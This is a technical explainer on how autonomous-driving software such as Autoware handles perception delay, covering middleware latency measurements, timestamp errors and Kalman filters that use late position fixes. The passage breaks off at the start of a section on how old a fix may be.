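# How self-driving software compensates for perception delay with state estimation and prediction

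## Where perception delay comes from and what it does

A self-driving car observes the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and a chain of programs turns the observations into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. This usually takes a few tenths of a second, and traffic keeps moving in the meantime, so each command is based on slightly outdated observations. Developers can shorten the delay with faster chips and more efficient software, but they cannot remove it. Driving software therefore also compensates for it by calculating where the car and the road users around it have probably moved since the sensors recorded them. It does this with state estimation, which combines noisy measurements into a best estimate of the current situation, and prediction, which works out what will happen next.

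### From the sensor to the wheels

Autoware, a popular open-source driving system, has a fairly typical layout. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration in which sensor data feed two parallel chains. The localization chain works out the position of the ego vehicle (the self-driving car itself) and has a 20 ms deadline. The perception chain finds and tracks other road users and runs on a 100 ms timer. Both chains feed into planning, which feeds a control module that runs on a 30 ms timer and sends commands to the actuators.

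Delay starts inside the sensor. A camera collects light over an exposure window and then reads the image off the chip. A rotating lidar is slower, taking 50 to 100 ms for a full turn. By then, the finished point cloud no longer matches the scene, as the survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes. For a typical lidar that turns ten times a second, *StrObe* (Frossard, Suo and colleagues, 2020) gives the delay from waiting for the whole sweep as 100 ms. That figure applies to the first points of the sweep, while the last ones hardly wait at all. The *StrObe* detector instead processes each packet of points as it arrives. Waiting for the scan can easily take longer than the computing. *SSCATeR* (2025) cites a lidar detector with an end-to-end processing time of 120 ms, of which the scan takes 100 ms.

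The frame then passes between programs through middleware, the software layer that carries timestamped messages between modules. ROS 2, which Autoware runs on, is a common example. One module publishes a message and others subscribe to it. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) describes how the software converts a sensor frame to a standard message type, flattens it into a string of bytes, transports it, unpacks it and rebuilds it in the form the receiving algorithm needs. Each step takes processor time, and queues can form between steps. A message may also have to wait after it arrives. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the default ROS 2 scheduler collects the functions that are ready to run and executes the whole batch before it looks for new ones. A message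 that arrives just after a collection has to wait until that batch finishes.

Next, a detector, usually a neural network, marks the objects in the frame. One frame gives their positions but usually not their speeds. The tracker estimates those by linking detections over time into objects with a position, a velocity and a history. Tracking can add further delay for a new object, because a single detection might be a false alarm. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022), a study from NVIDIA and Harvard of how fast perception must run to be safe, assumes that the system needs five frames to confirm a new road user. At ten frames a second, the fifth frame comes 0.4 s after the first.

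The prediction module then forecasts the paths of the tracked objects over the next seconds, and the planner picks a path for the ego vehicle that fits between them. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* describes a production computer that Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) built at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda. Its plan consists of 50 points spaced 0.1 s apart. A controller turns the plan into steering and braking commands, but the wheels take time to respond. *PLM-Net* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) cites earlier control work that models steering lag as a fixed 200 ms. Khalil and Kwon treat the actuator delay as constant and the software delay as variable, because the processing load changes with the scene.

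With so many stages, the neural network's running time alone is a poor guide to the total delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports road tests of DriveVA, a large driving model whose inference time met a 1.2 s deadline. But the median time from the newest input frame to the finished plan was 1.50 s, and every plan missed the deadline.

### Delay, data age and update rate

Any compensation starts from the capture time, the moment at which a sensor recorded the scene. Standard message formats have a field for it. ROS's *sensor_msgs/PointCloud2 Message* defines the time in a lidar message's header as the "time of sensor data acquisition", and the camera format, in a copy that Clearpath Robotics hosts, specifies the acquisition time of the image. But in He and Shi's experiments, all the ROS 2 sensor drivers stamped their data just before publishing it, so the timestamps left out the time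 already taken by the exposure, the scan and the driver. A late timestamp makes every later correction too short by the same amount. On a small test car, *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) found a delay of about 37 ms that the capture timestamp could not register. This included the camera's exposure and readout and the lag of the test display, so 37 ms is an upper limit for the camera's part.

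Perception delay is the time from capture until the perception result reaches the module that uses it. Data age is the time from capture until a module uses the data. It can be longer than perception delay because a module may not use a result as soon as it arrives, or may reuse it for several control cycles. End-to-end delay is the time from capture to the driving command based on the captured data.

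Published delay figures should be compared with care because studies measure between different points. Saito and colleagues measure up to the planner's output. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures up to the actuator's output, as do Khalil and Kwon, although they call the result "perception latency". The starting point also matters. One of the models in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* takes two images at a time, and its 95th-percentile delay, which 95% of plans stay under, was 2.01 s when measured from the older image.

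The update rate, which is the number of results per second, is different from all of these quantities. The Sony Honda computer starts a new cycle every 100 ms, but the average time from the camera's shutter to the planner's output is 296 ms, so about three frames are in progress at once. Similarly, a system can deliver ten results a second that are each 0.5 s old on arrival. Just before the next result arrives, the one in use is 0.6 s old. Doubling the rate to twenty a second would reduce that to 0.55 s, but each result would still be 0.5 s old on arrival.

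The gap between frames also delays the response to new events. If a child steps into the road just after a capture, the child first appears in the next frame, 0.1 s later, and the half-second delay starts only then. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026), like other research on real-time systems, therefore distinguishes the maximum data age, which runs from the acquisition of data to its use, from the maximum reaction time, which runs from an outside event to the system's first response.

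A low perception rate and a long delay also need different remedies. *Beyond Planning* (2026) lowered the perception rate in closed-loop driving tests while holding the latency at 0.1 s. At five results a second, the driving score collapsed when the controller held its last command until the next result arrived. The score stayed almost unchanged when the same network had a fast path that refreshed the command between results.

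A module that runs at a low rate can add extra delay if its timing is badly arranged. In an earlier version of the Sony Honda system, the module that merges the perception results ran on a fixed 100 ms clock and waited for every branch, so one late branch could delay the merge by another 100 ms. Saito and colleagues removed the clock and instead tagged all data on the main path with the midpoint of the front camera's exposure window as its capture time. The merge now starts as soon as the inputs with the same tag have arrived.

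### What a late result costs

The distance a car covers during a delay is its speed times the delay. At 40 mph, or about 17.9 m/s, He and Shi calculate that a car travels 1.79 m every 100 ms. On the Autoware vehicle they measured, the mean delay up to the driving decision was about half a second, or roughly 9 m at that speed.

*Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kopetz and Steiner, 2024) gives the example of a car driving at 25 m/s towards a rock, which its radar measures as 100 m away. To stop in that distance, the car must brake at v²/2s = 625/200 = 3.125 m/s². If the computer takes one second to calculate this, the car is only 75 m from the rock when it starts to brake. It still brakes at the rate calculated for 100 m, so it hits the rock at about 45 km/h.

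The computer can compensate for the delay by extrapolation, which uses a motion model (an assumed rule of movement) to estimate a later state from a past one. Before calculating the braking, it subtracts the 25 m that the car will cover during the delay. The required deceleration is then 625/150, or 4.17 m/s². The delay itself is unchanged, so the car has to brake harder than it would without one, but it stops in time instead of crashing.

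In this example the extrapolation is exact, because the rock stands still and the car holds its speed until it brakes. Kopetz and Steiner present the general method as a Taylor expansion, in which the position after a delay τ is

x(t + τ) = x(t) + v·τ + ½·a·τ² + …

where v is the speed and a the acceleration at time t. A constant-velocity model keeps the first two terms. For steady motion it removes the error completely. If the object accelerates or brakes at a constant rate a throughout the delay, the model leaves a position error of ½·a·τ² and a speed error of a·τ. For a car that brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and has not yet come to a stop, this gives:

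| Delay | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.03 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.27 m | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 3 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 3 m | 6 m/s |

When a constant-velocity model is applied to an object with constant acceleration, doubling the delay doubles the speed error and quadruples the position error. The model is good enough for most purposes at a delay of 0.1 s, but not at 1 s.

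The direction of the error matters too. Suppose the car ahead was doing 20 m/s when it began to brake. Without correction, a position that is half a second old is 9.25 m behind the car's true position. Extrapolation shrinks the error to 0.75 m, but the calculated car is now ahead of the real one and 3 m/s faster. Both errors are dangerous for a car following behind, because they make the gap seem larger and slower to close than it is.

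The software can also keep the acceleration term, which helps if the braking began before the capture and the tracker has measured it well. But acceleration is harder to measure than speed because it is calculated from differences between uncertain speeds. The formula multiplies any error in acceleration by half the square of the delay. It multiplies any error in speed by the delay, so a speed that is 1 m/s too high adds half a metre of position error after 0.5 s. No formula can recover braking that began after the capture, because no measurement contains it yet.

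### The Kalman filter in numbers

Most estimators in driving software are forms of the Kalman filter, which alternates between making a prediction and correcting it with a measurement, and calculates the uncertainty of each estimate. The example below follows the equations in ROS Index's *autoware_kalman_filter*, the documentation for Autoware's filter package, simplified to track only the position of a car ahead, measured along the road. It assumes that the car's speed is known to be 20 m/s and that the filter takes a step every 0.1 s.

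The filter stores an estimate and its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of the error. Suppose the estimate is 50.00 m with a variance of 0.02 m². The designer also supplies Q, the variance that each step of movement adds because no car moves exactly as the model assumes, and R, the variance of the measurement. This example uses Q = 0.01 and R = 0.09, the values in the tests of Autoware's package, so the sensor is typically off by 0.3 m.

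Predict: in 0.1 s the car moves 2 m, so the new position is 52.00 m. The variance rises by Q, to 0.03.

Compare: the sensor reports 52.40 m, which is 0.40 m more than the prediction.

In the correction step, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction it moves, called the Kalman gain, is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted and measurement variances, or 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.09) = 0.25. The prediction and measurement differ by 0.40 m, so the estimate moves 0.10 m, to 52.10 m. Its variance falls to 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0225 (a standard deviation of 0.15 m), which is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the measurement.

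If the measurements stop, the filter can keep predicting, 2 m per step, but each step adds 0.01 to the variance and no measurement reduces it. The standard deviation grows from 0.15 m to 0.27 m after half a second and 0.35 m after a full second. If a measurement then arrives, the gain is 0.58 instead of 0.25, so the measurement counts for more than twice as much as before. In a real tracker the uncertainty grows faster, because the speed is also an estimate. A standard deviation of 0.5 m/s in the speed would by itself produce a standard deviation of 0.5 m in the position after one second.

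The variance is only as accurate as the assumptions used to compute it. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² during that second without measurements, the predicted position is off by 3 m, more than eight of the filter's standard deviations. A larger Q would allow for such behaviour, but the estimate would then follow the sensor noise more closely in ordinary driving.

Late measurements cause a different problem. Suppose a perfectly accurate measurement arrives half a second after its capture time, and the filter compares it with the car's present position. If the car has moved 10 m in the meantime, the filter computes a false discrepancy of 10 m, and with a gain of 0.25 it moves a correct estimate back by 2.5 m. The filter should instead compare the measurement with the car's position at the capture time.

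### Why the present needs a forecast

Perception delay makes state estimation partly a prediction problem. Without delay, the filter would only estimate where the car ahead is, and the prediction module would forecast where it is going. With a delay of half a second, the newest measurement describes the road half a second ago, so the filter has to forecast the present. Like other forecasts, this one can be wrong, mainly because it assumes that nobody has braked or swerved since the sensor captured the data. The delay also means that if the prediction module's five-second path starts at the capture time, the first half second is already over when the planner receives it.

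Aligning data in time is only part of compensating for delay. In the Sony Honda computer, results from slower side branches, such as sign recognition, differ in capture time from the front camera, so the merging module uses a constant-velocity model to shift them to the camera's capture time. All the inputs then describe the same moment, but that moment is still about 0.3 s before the planner's output, and the software has to compensate for that gap too.

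Strictly, the software should forecast to a time later than the present. Kopetz and Steiner argue that it should extrapolate to the moment the command takes effect, which includes the actuator's lag. The software must know that moment before it starts the calculation, so they favour systems that run on a fixed schedule, where the moment is known in advance. In systems where each program starts whenever its data arrive, the calculation time depends on the data, and the extrapolation error is larger. At 20 m/s, a delay 0.1 s longer than assumed puts the forecast 2 m off, even if the motion model is perfect.

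## Delay measured on a vehicle running Autoware

Autoware is a ROS 2 application built from many small units, called nodes, that exchange messages over named channels, called topics. Version 1.7.1, which *ipc_shared_ptr* (2026) uses as a test load, has 223 nodes and 227 topics. Autoware's documentation groups the nodes into components such as sensing, localization, perception, planning and control. When a node publishes a result on a topic, ROS 2 runs a function, called a callback, in every node that subscribes to that topic. This design makes it easy to swap one detector for another, but a lidar scan has to pass through a long series of nodes before it affects the steering, and every handover takes time.

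### How messages add delay

Two nodes in the same process share memory, so one can pass a scan to the other by giving its address. Ishikawa-Aso and Kato (2025) explain in *ROS 2 Agnocast* that Autoware does not run everything this way because a node that crashes takes down every other node in its process. Developers therefore spread the nodes over separate processes, which normally cannot read each other's memory. ROS 2 then has to convert each message into bytes (serialization) and copy it across, usually with software that follows the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. Larger messages take longer, and a lidar scan of 115,200 points takes up 1.4 MB for the coordinates alone.

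Shared-memory transports can avoid the copying, but the established ones need each message's size in advance. Almost all of Autoware's nodes use messages with variable-length arrays, because the same code has to work with many types of sensor. IceOryx, one of these transports, still serializes such messages, and in Ishikawa-Aso and Kato's benchmark it was slower than ordinary DDS.

Messages also spend time waiting. Casini and colleagues describe two ways to send them. In synchronous mode, the publishing callback stops until the message is sent. In asynchronous mode, the callback hands the message to a separate thread and continues, but that thread may have to wait for a processor. The message then joins a queue at the receiver. The default ROS 2 scheduler works in batches and runs each callback at most once per batch. If three messages arrive for the same callback during one batch, the third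 has to wait for two more batches to finish.

According to *Work-in-Progress* (2025), Autoware runs some callbacks on timers, rather than when a message arrives, so that the next module receives data at the rate it needs. A message that arrives just after a 100 ms timer fires waits almost 100 ms to be processed. Other callbacks combine messages from several topics, and ROS 2's ApproximateTime policy holds early messages until it has a set with similar timestamps. A newer policy, LatestTime, avoids this wait by combining each new message with the latest one from every other topic, but it doesn't limit how far apart their capture times can be.

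### Half a second from driver to plan

He and Shi measured the combined effect on a full-size self-driving vehicle with a 32-core computer, seven cameras and a lidar that scans ten times a second. The vehicle ran the March 2024 release of Autoware, and they recorded five ten-minute runs. Their measurement starts when the sensor drivers publish their data and ends when the planning module makes its decision. It excludes the time the sensors take to capture the data and the time the steering and brakes take to respond.

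The mean delay was 522 ms. The table breaks it down by module, in milliseconds. The p95 and p99 columns give the values that 95% and 99% of cases stay under.

| Module | Mean | Communication (mean) | p95 | p99 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 91 | 76 | 127 | 158 | 250 |
| Localization | 31 | 12 | 67 | 91 | 260 |
| Perception | 281 | 169 | 396 | 521 | 515 |
| Planning | 119 | 112 | 198 | 267 | 392 |
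| Total | 522 | 369 | 789 | 1,037 | 1,418 |

Communication accounts for about 369 ms of the mean, or 71%, and computing for the remaining 152 ms or so. The planning row is the most surprising, with 112 ms of communication and only 7 ms of computing. Plans and object lists are much smaller than lidar scans, so the time spent copying them is unlikely to explain the 112 ms. He and Shi timed each transfer from the sender's publication to its delivery at the receiver, which can include time spent waiting for a processor or a busy node.

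Ishikawa-Aso and Kato replayed recorded data through Autoware's 2024.07 release and changed the transport on one topic, which carries scans from the largest lidar to the node that merges the scans from all the lidars. Their transport, Agnocast, lets the receiving process read the message directly in the sender's memory. The mean time for this part of the chain fell from 64.5 to 54.5 ms and the maximum from 99.5 to 74.3 ms, so this one large transfer had added about 10 ms on average. The four preprocessing nodes before it already shared a process and could pass scans without copying. He and Shi's figure for communication in preprocessing was 76 ms, so their vehicle probably had more transfers between processes, or more waiting. Communication could therefore account for a much smaller share of the delay in another installation of Autoware.

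The figures for tail latency, the delay in the slowest cases, need more caution than the means. The p95, p99 and maximum totals are exact sums of the module figures, not percentiles of complete cycles, so they would be correct only if all the modules were slow at the same time. When one module is slow, the others are often normal, so probably fewer than 1% of cycles took longer than the p99 total of 1,037 ms. The maximum total of 1,418 ms adds up each module's slowest time from anywhere in the runs, so it is an upper limit for the recorded delays. The perception row also contains an error, because its maximum is lower than its p99.

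If the test vehicle ran localization and perception side by side, as in the layout that Yano and Azumi describe, the mean total does not describe the path of any one piece of data. The mean delay would be 491 ms for the path through perception and 241 ms for the path through localization. The planner would then work with a position for the car and a list of objects that differ in age by a quarter of a second. At 40 mph the car travels 4.5 m in that time, so the software has to bring both to the same moment before it can compare them.

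### Freshness over completeness

To reduce the communication delay, He and Shi built a transport called Sensor-in-Memory (SIM) for nodes on the same computer. Each sensor has its own region of shared memory with two buffers. The sensor driver writes a new frame into one buffer while the other holds the last complete frame. The driver then changes an index to point readers to the new frame. SIM keeps the data in the format the algorithms use, so it needs no conversion or serialization.

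He and Shi write that a reader never receives a half-written frame. This is true as long as the reader finishes copying a frame before the driver returns to the same buffer. The reader has about 0.1 s to do so at ten scans a second, but only about 8 ms with a camera at 120 frames a second.

SIM has no queue. If frames arrive faster than a node can process them, new frames overwrite old ones before the node processes them. He and Shi describe this as putting freshness before completeness.

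A node that processes every scan in order can fall far behind. If scans arrive every 100 ms and the node needs 122 ms for each, then after a minute 600 scans have arrived but the node has processed only about 490, so it is working on data that are 11 s old. Real queues have a size limit, but every scan in the queue still adds to the delay. If the node always takes the newest scan instead, it skips about 18% of the scans, and no scan it processes has waited longer than 100 ms.

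Skipping frames also delays the confirmation of new objects. A tracker that needs five frames to confirm an object would have them after 0.49 s instead of 0.4 s. The method suits lidar scans better than gyroscope data. Each lidar scan shows the whole scene, so a newer one largely replaces an older one. A gyroscope measures how fast the car is turning, and localization adds up these measurements to track the car's heading, so every lost sample leaves a gap.

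The driving software in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* also processes only the latest data in each module to keep the delay down. But Casini and colleagues cite an analysis in which overwriting made the end-to-end delay longer in some cases than a first-in, first-out queue would have.

On the vehicle, He and Shi replaced only the localization module's transport. With the original transport, preprocessing and localization together took 122 ms per scan, longer than the 100 ms between scans, and the module delivered 7.5 positions a second. With SIM, the time fell below 100 ms and the rate rose to 9.5 a second, about as fast as the lidar delivered scans. The original configuration also kept just one message per queue, so the improvement probably came more from faster transfers than from overwriting.

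He and Shi also project that SIM would cut the mean delay from 522 to 290 ms if all the modules used it. At 40 mph, the car would then travel 4.1 m less before it starts to brake. They calculated the 290 ms from the measured communication delay of each link and did not run the vehicle in that configuration, so the real reduction could be different. For example, if a module runs on a timer, a message that arrives 30 ms earlier may wait 30 ms longer.

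In their bench tests on a small NVIDIA computer, sending a camera image took 0.25 ms on average with SIM and 3.4 ms with Fast DDS, the DDS software that the vehicle used. The saving of about 3 ms per transfer is far less than the projected 232 ms. However, the test images were much smaller than the vehicle's and the computer was not running Autoware, so these tests do not settle the question either.

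### When the timestamp is late

Faster transport shortens the delay, but the software still has to compensate for the rest, so it needs to know how old the data are. It calculates the age by subtracting the timestamp from the current time. The drivers in He and Shi's study stamped the data only at publication, so the calculated age is too low, and no later module can recover the missing time from the message. For example, the first points of a 100 ms lidar scan are on average around 0.6 s old at the planning decision, rather than the calculated 0.5 s.

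A late timestamp puts objects in the wrong place. Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s towards a parked van. The lidar measures the van 50 m ahead, and the driver stamps the scan 60 ms late. By then, the car has moved 1.2 m. The software adds the 50 m to the car's position at the stamped time, so the van appears 1.2 m farther away than it is. If the van were coming towards the car at 20 m/s, the error would be 2.4 m. If it were driving ahead of the car at the same speed, there would be no error, because the distance between them would not have changed. In general,

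distance error = closing speed × timestamp error

The error is largest for objects that the car is approaching quickly, and it makes them seem farther away.

If the timestamp is always late by the same amount, developers can measure the offset and subtract it. An offset that varies is harder to correct and distorts calculated speeds. For example, a vehicle at 20 m/s moves 2 m between two scans taken 100 ms apart. Its calculated speed is 25 m/s if the timestamps are 80 ms apart and 16.7 m/s if they are 120 ms apart. A tracker smooths out some of this variation, but the smoothing makes it respond more slowly to real changes in speed.

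Clocks that disagree have the same effect. *The Matter of Time* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example in which two roadside units observed the same object half a second apart. The object was moving at 6.3 m/s, but its calculated speed was 2.3 m/s because one unit's clock was off by 849 ms.

Clock errors are the easier problem to solve. Liu and colleagues' first product synchronized its clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), and the times of different sensors varied by up to 20 ms. Switching to the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) reduced the variation to about 0.1 ms. Synchronization can fail while the car is driving, so the software also has to monitor it. TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, describes its monitoring tool in *Design*. The tool is meant to update its diagnosis about once a second, because TIER IV assumes that clocks take several seconds to drift far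 enough apart to cause trouble.

Many sensors cannot report whether their clocks are synchronized. For these, TIER IV's *Sensor Driver Integration* recommends that the driver software compare the sensor's timestamp with the arrival time of the data packet. The alarm threshold has to be stricter than the error the software can tolerate. If two sensors' clocks must stay within 10 ms of each other, each may be off by no more than 5 ms, because they could drift in opposite directions.

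Even with perfect clocks, a timestamp is wrong if the device driver reads the clock at the wrong moment. Liu and colleagues therefore stamp camera, radar and motion-sensor data where they enter the computer chip, before they pass through the operating system. Some delay remains between the measurement and this point, but it is short and nearly constant, so the software can correct for it. Stamping later makes the error less predictable. *The Syncline Model* (2022) notes that a common type of USB chip can delay data by up to 16 ms. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, a 16 ms delay alone causes an error of 0.64 m.

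Driver developers often have no better option. Autoware.Auto's *Time Synchronization Discussion*, a developers' thread from an earlier branch of the project, lists several reasons. Some sensors have no internal clock, or have one but do not transmit its time. Others count only from the moment they were switched on, or send an incomplete date and time. Sometimes the sensor sends all the necessary time information but the ROS driver does not read it. The developer who started the thread doubted whether Autoware should try to solve this for users, because each sensor would need its own solution.

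### Carrying the exposure time through the chain

A later module can also overwrite a correct timestamp. In the earlier version of the Sony Honda system that Saito and colleagues describe, the module that merged the perception results stamped its output with the time of the merge, so the modules after it received that time instead of the camera's timestamp. If the merge took place 200 ms after the exposure and the planner finished at 296 ms, the data would appear to be only 96 ms old, and any extrapolation based on the new timestamp would cover about a third of the real delay.

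With the exposure-time tag of the new design, every module up to the planner's output can calculate the true age of its input.

The method depends on precise timing at the sensors. The cameras deliver an image every 33 ms and the lidar a scan every 50 ms. Saito and colleagues trigger the sensors so that the middle of the camera exposure coincides with the middle of the lidar scan. When they ran the system without this synchronization, the camera and lidar data arrived at irregular intervals and the step that combines them started late. The modules after it exceeded their allotted time, and some stopped before finishing. The older design tolerated more sensor drift because it realigned the data when combining it.

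*Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) also recommends triggering sensors in hardware and stamping the data as close to the measurement as possible. But it warns that this is difficult because it usually requires custom electronics and detailed knowledge of each sensor.

The Sony Honda system's delay averaged 296 ms, with a standard deviation of 15 ms and a budget of 350 ms. That average is well below the 522 ms on He and Shi's vehicle, even though the Sony Honda measurement starts earlier. But the two systems run different software on different computers, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to exposure-time alignment. Saito and colleagues tested only stationary and predefined scenarios. They expect the delay to vary more in real traffic, where the number of objects and lanes changes, and they have not proved an upper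 limit on the delay.

### Calculating the oldest possible data

Measurements show only the delays that occurred during a test. Real-time systems researchers try to calculate the longest delay that could occur, using the structure of the software. For a chain of callbacks from sensor to actuator, they calculate the maximum data age (from capture to use) and the maximum reaction time (from an outside event to the response).

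Casini and colleagues report a proof that these two values are equal once the system has finished starting up. In the earlier example of a system that delivers ten results a second, each 0.5 s old, both are 0.6 s.

For a chain of tasks that run on timers, *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) gives the sum of all the periods and worst-case response times as a simple upper limit on the age of the data. A task's response time runs from when its timer fires to when it finishes. Suppose perception has a period of 100 ms and a worst-case response time of 80 ms, planning has 100 ms and 50 ms, and control has 30 ms and 5 ms. The periods add up to 230 ms and the response times to 135 ms, so the data can be up to 365 ms old. A faster processor would shorten only the response times, which make up less than half of that total.

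Developers can use such calculations to configure a system better. Casini and colleagues describe a study in which researchers optimized the timer periods, priorities and assignment of nodes to schedulers in racing software. This halved the calculated upper limit on delay but reduced the longest measured delay by only 20%. The limit had probably been much higher than any delay that occurs in practice.

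Another method makes the delay more constant instead of shorter. The chain computes its result as fast as it can but publishes it only at a fixed time. Most results then arrive later than necessary, but the software can predict ahead by an amount of time set in advance. Developers can also set different fixed delays for city and highway driving.

These calculations are still unreliable for a complete driving system. They require the longest running time of every callback, which Yano and Azumi point out depends on the scene, the state of the hardware and what else is running. Most of the models also leave out the graphics processor, which runs many of the neural networks. Yano and Azumi conclude that developers cannot rule out occasional missed deadlines, so the car needs a fallback for them. They also list tools that measure delays in the running software. CARET, which Ishikawa-Aso and Kato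 used for their test, measures the time along a chosen path through the nodes. TILDE tracks the freshness of individual messages and detects missed deadlines while the system is running.

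## Autoware's position filter: using measurements that arrive late

Autoware needs the ego vehicle's position before it can place anything else on the map. By default, it matches lidar scans to a stored map to get a position fix (a position and a heading). According to Autoware's *Localization component design*, the fix is accurate to about 10 cm in built-up areas, where there is plenty to match. But it arrives late because preprocessing and localization take time (122 ms per scan on He and Shi's vehicle). At 20 m/s, a fix that is 100 ms old is 2 m behind the car, about twenty times the fix's own error.

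Between fixes, Autoware uses the wheel speed and a gyroscope to calculate how the car has moved. A program called the EKF localizer combines this movement with the fixes. EKF stands for extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter that can handle curved motion. The localizer publishes an estimate of the car's current position 50 times a second by default.

### What a late fix does to an ordinary filter

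Suppose a car drives along a straight line at a known 20 m/s and the filter runs 50 steps a second, so the car moves 0.4 m per step. The filter puts the car at 100.00 m now and put it at 98.00 m five steps (100 ms) ago. A fix of 98.30 m then arrives that was captured five steps ago. It shows that the car was 0.30 m farther along than the filter had estimated for that time, so the current estimate should move forward.

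A filter that treats the fix as current compares it with the current estimate of 100.00 m and calculates a discrepancy of 1.70 m in the wrong direction. With a variance of 0.04 m² for the estimate and 0.09 m² for the fix, the gain is 0.31, so the estimate moves back 0.52 m to 99.48 m. If the fix was exact, the car is at 100.30 m, so the error has grown from 0.30 to 0.82 m. The filter's variance still falls to 0.028 m², even though its estimate is now less accurate.

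If every fix is 100 ms old and the car is moving at 20 m/s, the estimate eventually settles 2 m behind the car. The fixes then agree with the estimate, so the filter cannot detect the error as long as the speed stays constant.

### Storing the recent past

The remedy in Autoware's *kalman_filter*, the documentation of the underlying filter package, is to keep recent states in the filter along with the present one. The state vector grows from x_k, the state at step k, to

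x_e = [x_k, x_(k−1), x_(k−2), …, x_(k−d+1)]

where d is the number of states stored. In the EKF localizer, each of these states consists of six numbers: two position coordinates, the heading, a correction for a sensor mounted at a slight angle, the forward speed and the turning rate. For d = 4, the matrices that move the filter forward by one step are:

```
        A  0  0  0              Q  0  0  0
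A_e  =  I  0  0  0      Q_e  =  0  0  0  0
        0  I  0  0              0  0  0  0
        0  0  I  0              0  0  0  0
```

A is the ordinary motion model for one step, I copies a state unchanged, and Q is the uncertainty that one step of movement adds. Multiplying the vector by A_e calculates a new present state from the old one, shifts each stored state back one place, and drops the oldest. Q_e adds uncertainty only to the new present state, because the stored states already include the earlier movements.

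The filter also tracks the covariances between these states, which measure how their errors are related. For example, if the filter placed the car 0.3 m too far back five steps ago and has calculated the movement correctly since, it still places the car 0.3 m too far back now.

When a fix arrives, the filter works out its age from the timestamp and compares it with the stored state of the same age. It then corrects every state in the vector, including the present one. In one dimension, the gain for each state is

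gain = covariance with the state at the capture time / (variance of the state at the capture time + R)

where R is the variance of the fix. The table applies this to the example. It assumes that each step adds 0.002 m² of variance, which is the same rate as in the earlier Kalman filter example, and that no other fix has arrived in the last five steps.

| | Five steps ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the fix | 98.00 m | 100.00 m |
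| Variance before the fix | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Covariance with the state five steps ago | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gain | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimate after the fix | 98.075 m | 100.075 m |
| Variance after the fix | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |

The fix was 0.30 m ahead of the stored state, so both estimates move forward by a quarter of that, or 0.075 m. The result is the same as if the fix had arrived on time and the filter had then predicted five steps ahead. Rewinding the filter to the capture time and replaying the steps since then would also give these numbers. The delay still makes the present estimate less certain. Its variance is 0.0325 instead of 0.0225, and the extra 0.01 comes from the five steps of movement after the fix was captured.

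Autoware's published general formula for the gain uses each state's own variance where it should use the covariance. That would give a gain of 0.33 for the present state and correct it too far. This is probably a notation error, since the extended matrices on the same page lead to the covariance.

The covariances become more useful when the filter also estimates speed, because a car that is farther along than expected has probably been driving faster than expected. If the covariance between the position and speed errors is 0.02, the same fix raises the estimated speed by 0.05 m/s. Over 0.1 s, this moves the estimated present position forward by another 5 mm.

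They also prevent an old fix from overriding a newer one. If a very accurate fix of the present position, with a variance of 0.01, had arrived just before the late one, the covariance between the present state and the state five steps ago would have fallen from 0.03 to 0.006. The late fix would then have moved the present estimate by only 6% of the discrepancy instead of 25%.

### Shifting the measurement instead

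In *Location Estimation using Delayed Measurements*, Bak, Larsen and colleagues (1998) studied late position fixes on a small guided vehicle. The vehicle found its position by photographing marks on a wall, and counted the turns of its wheels between photographs. Image processing was so slow that some vehicles of the time stopped and waited for the result. The paper gives the delay as 30 to 40 samples (1.2 to 1.6 s at 40 ms per sample) in one passage and 70 to 75 samples (2.8 to 3 s) in another.

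Bak and colleagues already called the extended state vector a classical approach, but considered it convenient only for short, constant delays. Each photograph measured three quantities (two coordinates and the heading), so a delay of 75 samples would have added 225 numbers to the state. They preferred to shift the measurement. When a late fix arrives, their filter adds the movement that it has estimated since the capture time:

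shifted fix = late fix + (present estimate − estimate at the capture time)

In the example above, the shifted fix is 98.30 + (100.00 − 98.00) = 100.30 m, which differs from the present estimate by the correct 0.30 m. But the shifted fix is less certain than a fresh one, because it includes the filter's estimate of the movement. The filter therefore has to reduce the gain, here from 0.31 to 0.25.

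Another method updates the filter's variance at the capture time and corrects the position when the result arrives. Until then, the filter is too confident and may reject other good measurements. Running a second filter in parallel avoids this.

In Bak and colleagues' test, the vehicle drove straight along a wall at less than 0.15 m/s while a ceiling camera recorded its true position to within about 10 mm. Shifting the measurements made a significant difference only in the direction of travel. At that speed, the vehicle moves less than 0.45 m even during a 3 s delay. Bak and colleagues expected a much larger effect if the vehicle turned during the delay, but did not test this.

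With 50 stored states of six numbers each, Autoware's vector has 300 entries, more than the size Bak and colleagues wanted to avoid. Computers are much faster now, and a prediction step mostly copies old values, so the larger vector adds little computing time. Storing these states lets the filter handle a different delay for each measurement.

### How old a fix may be

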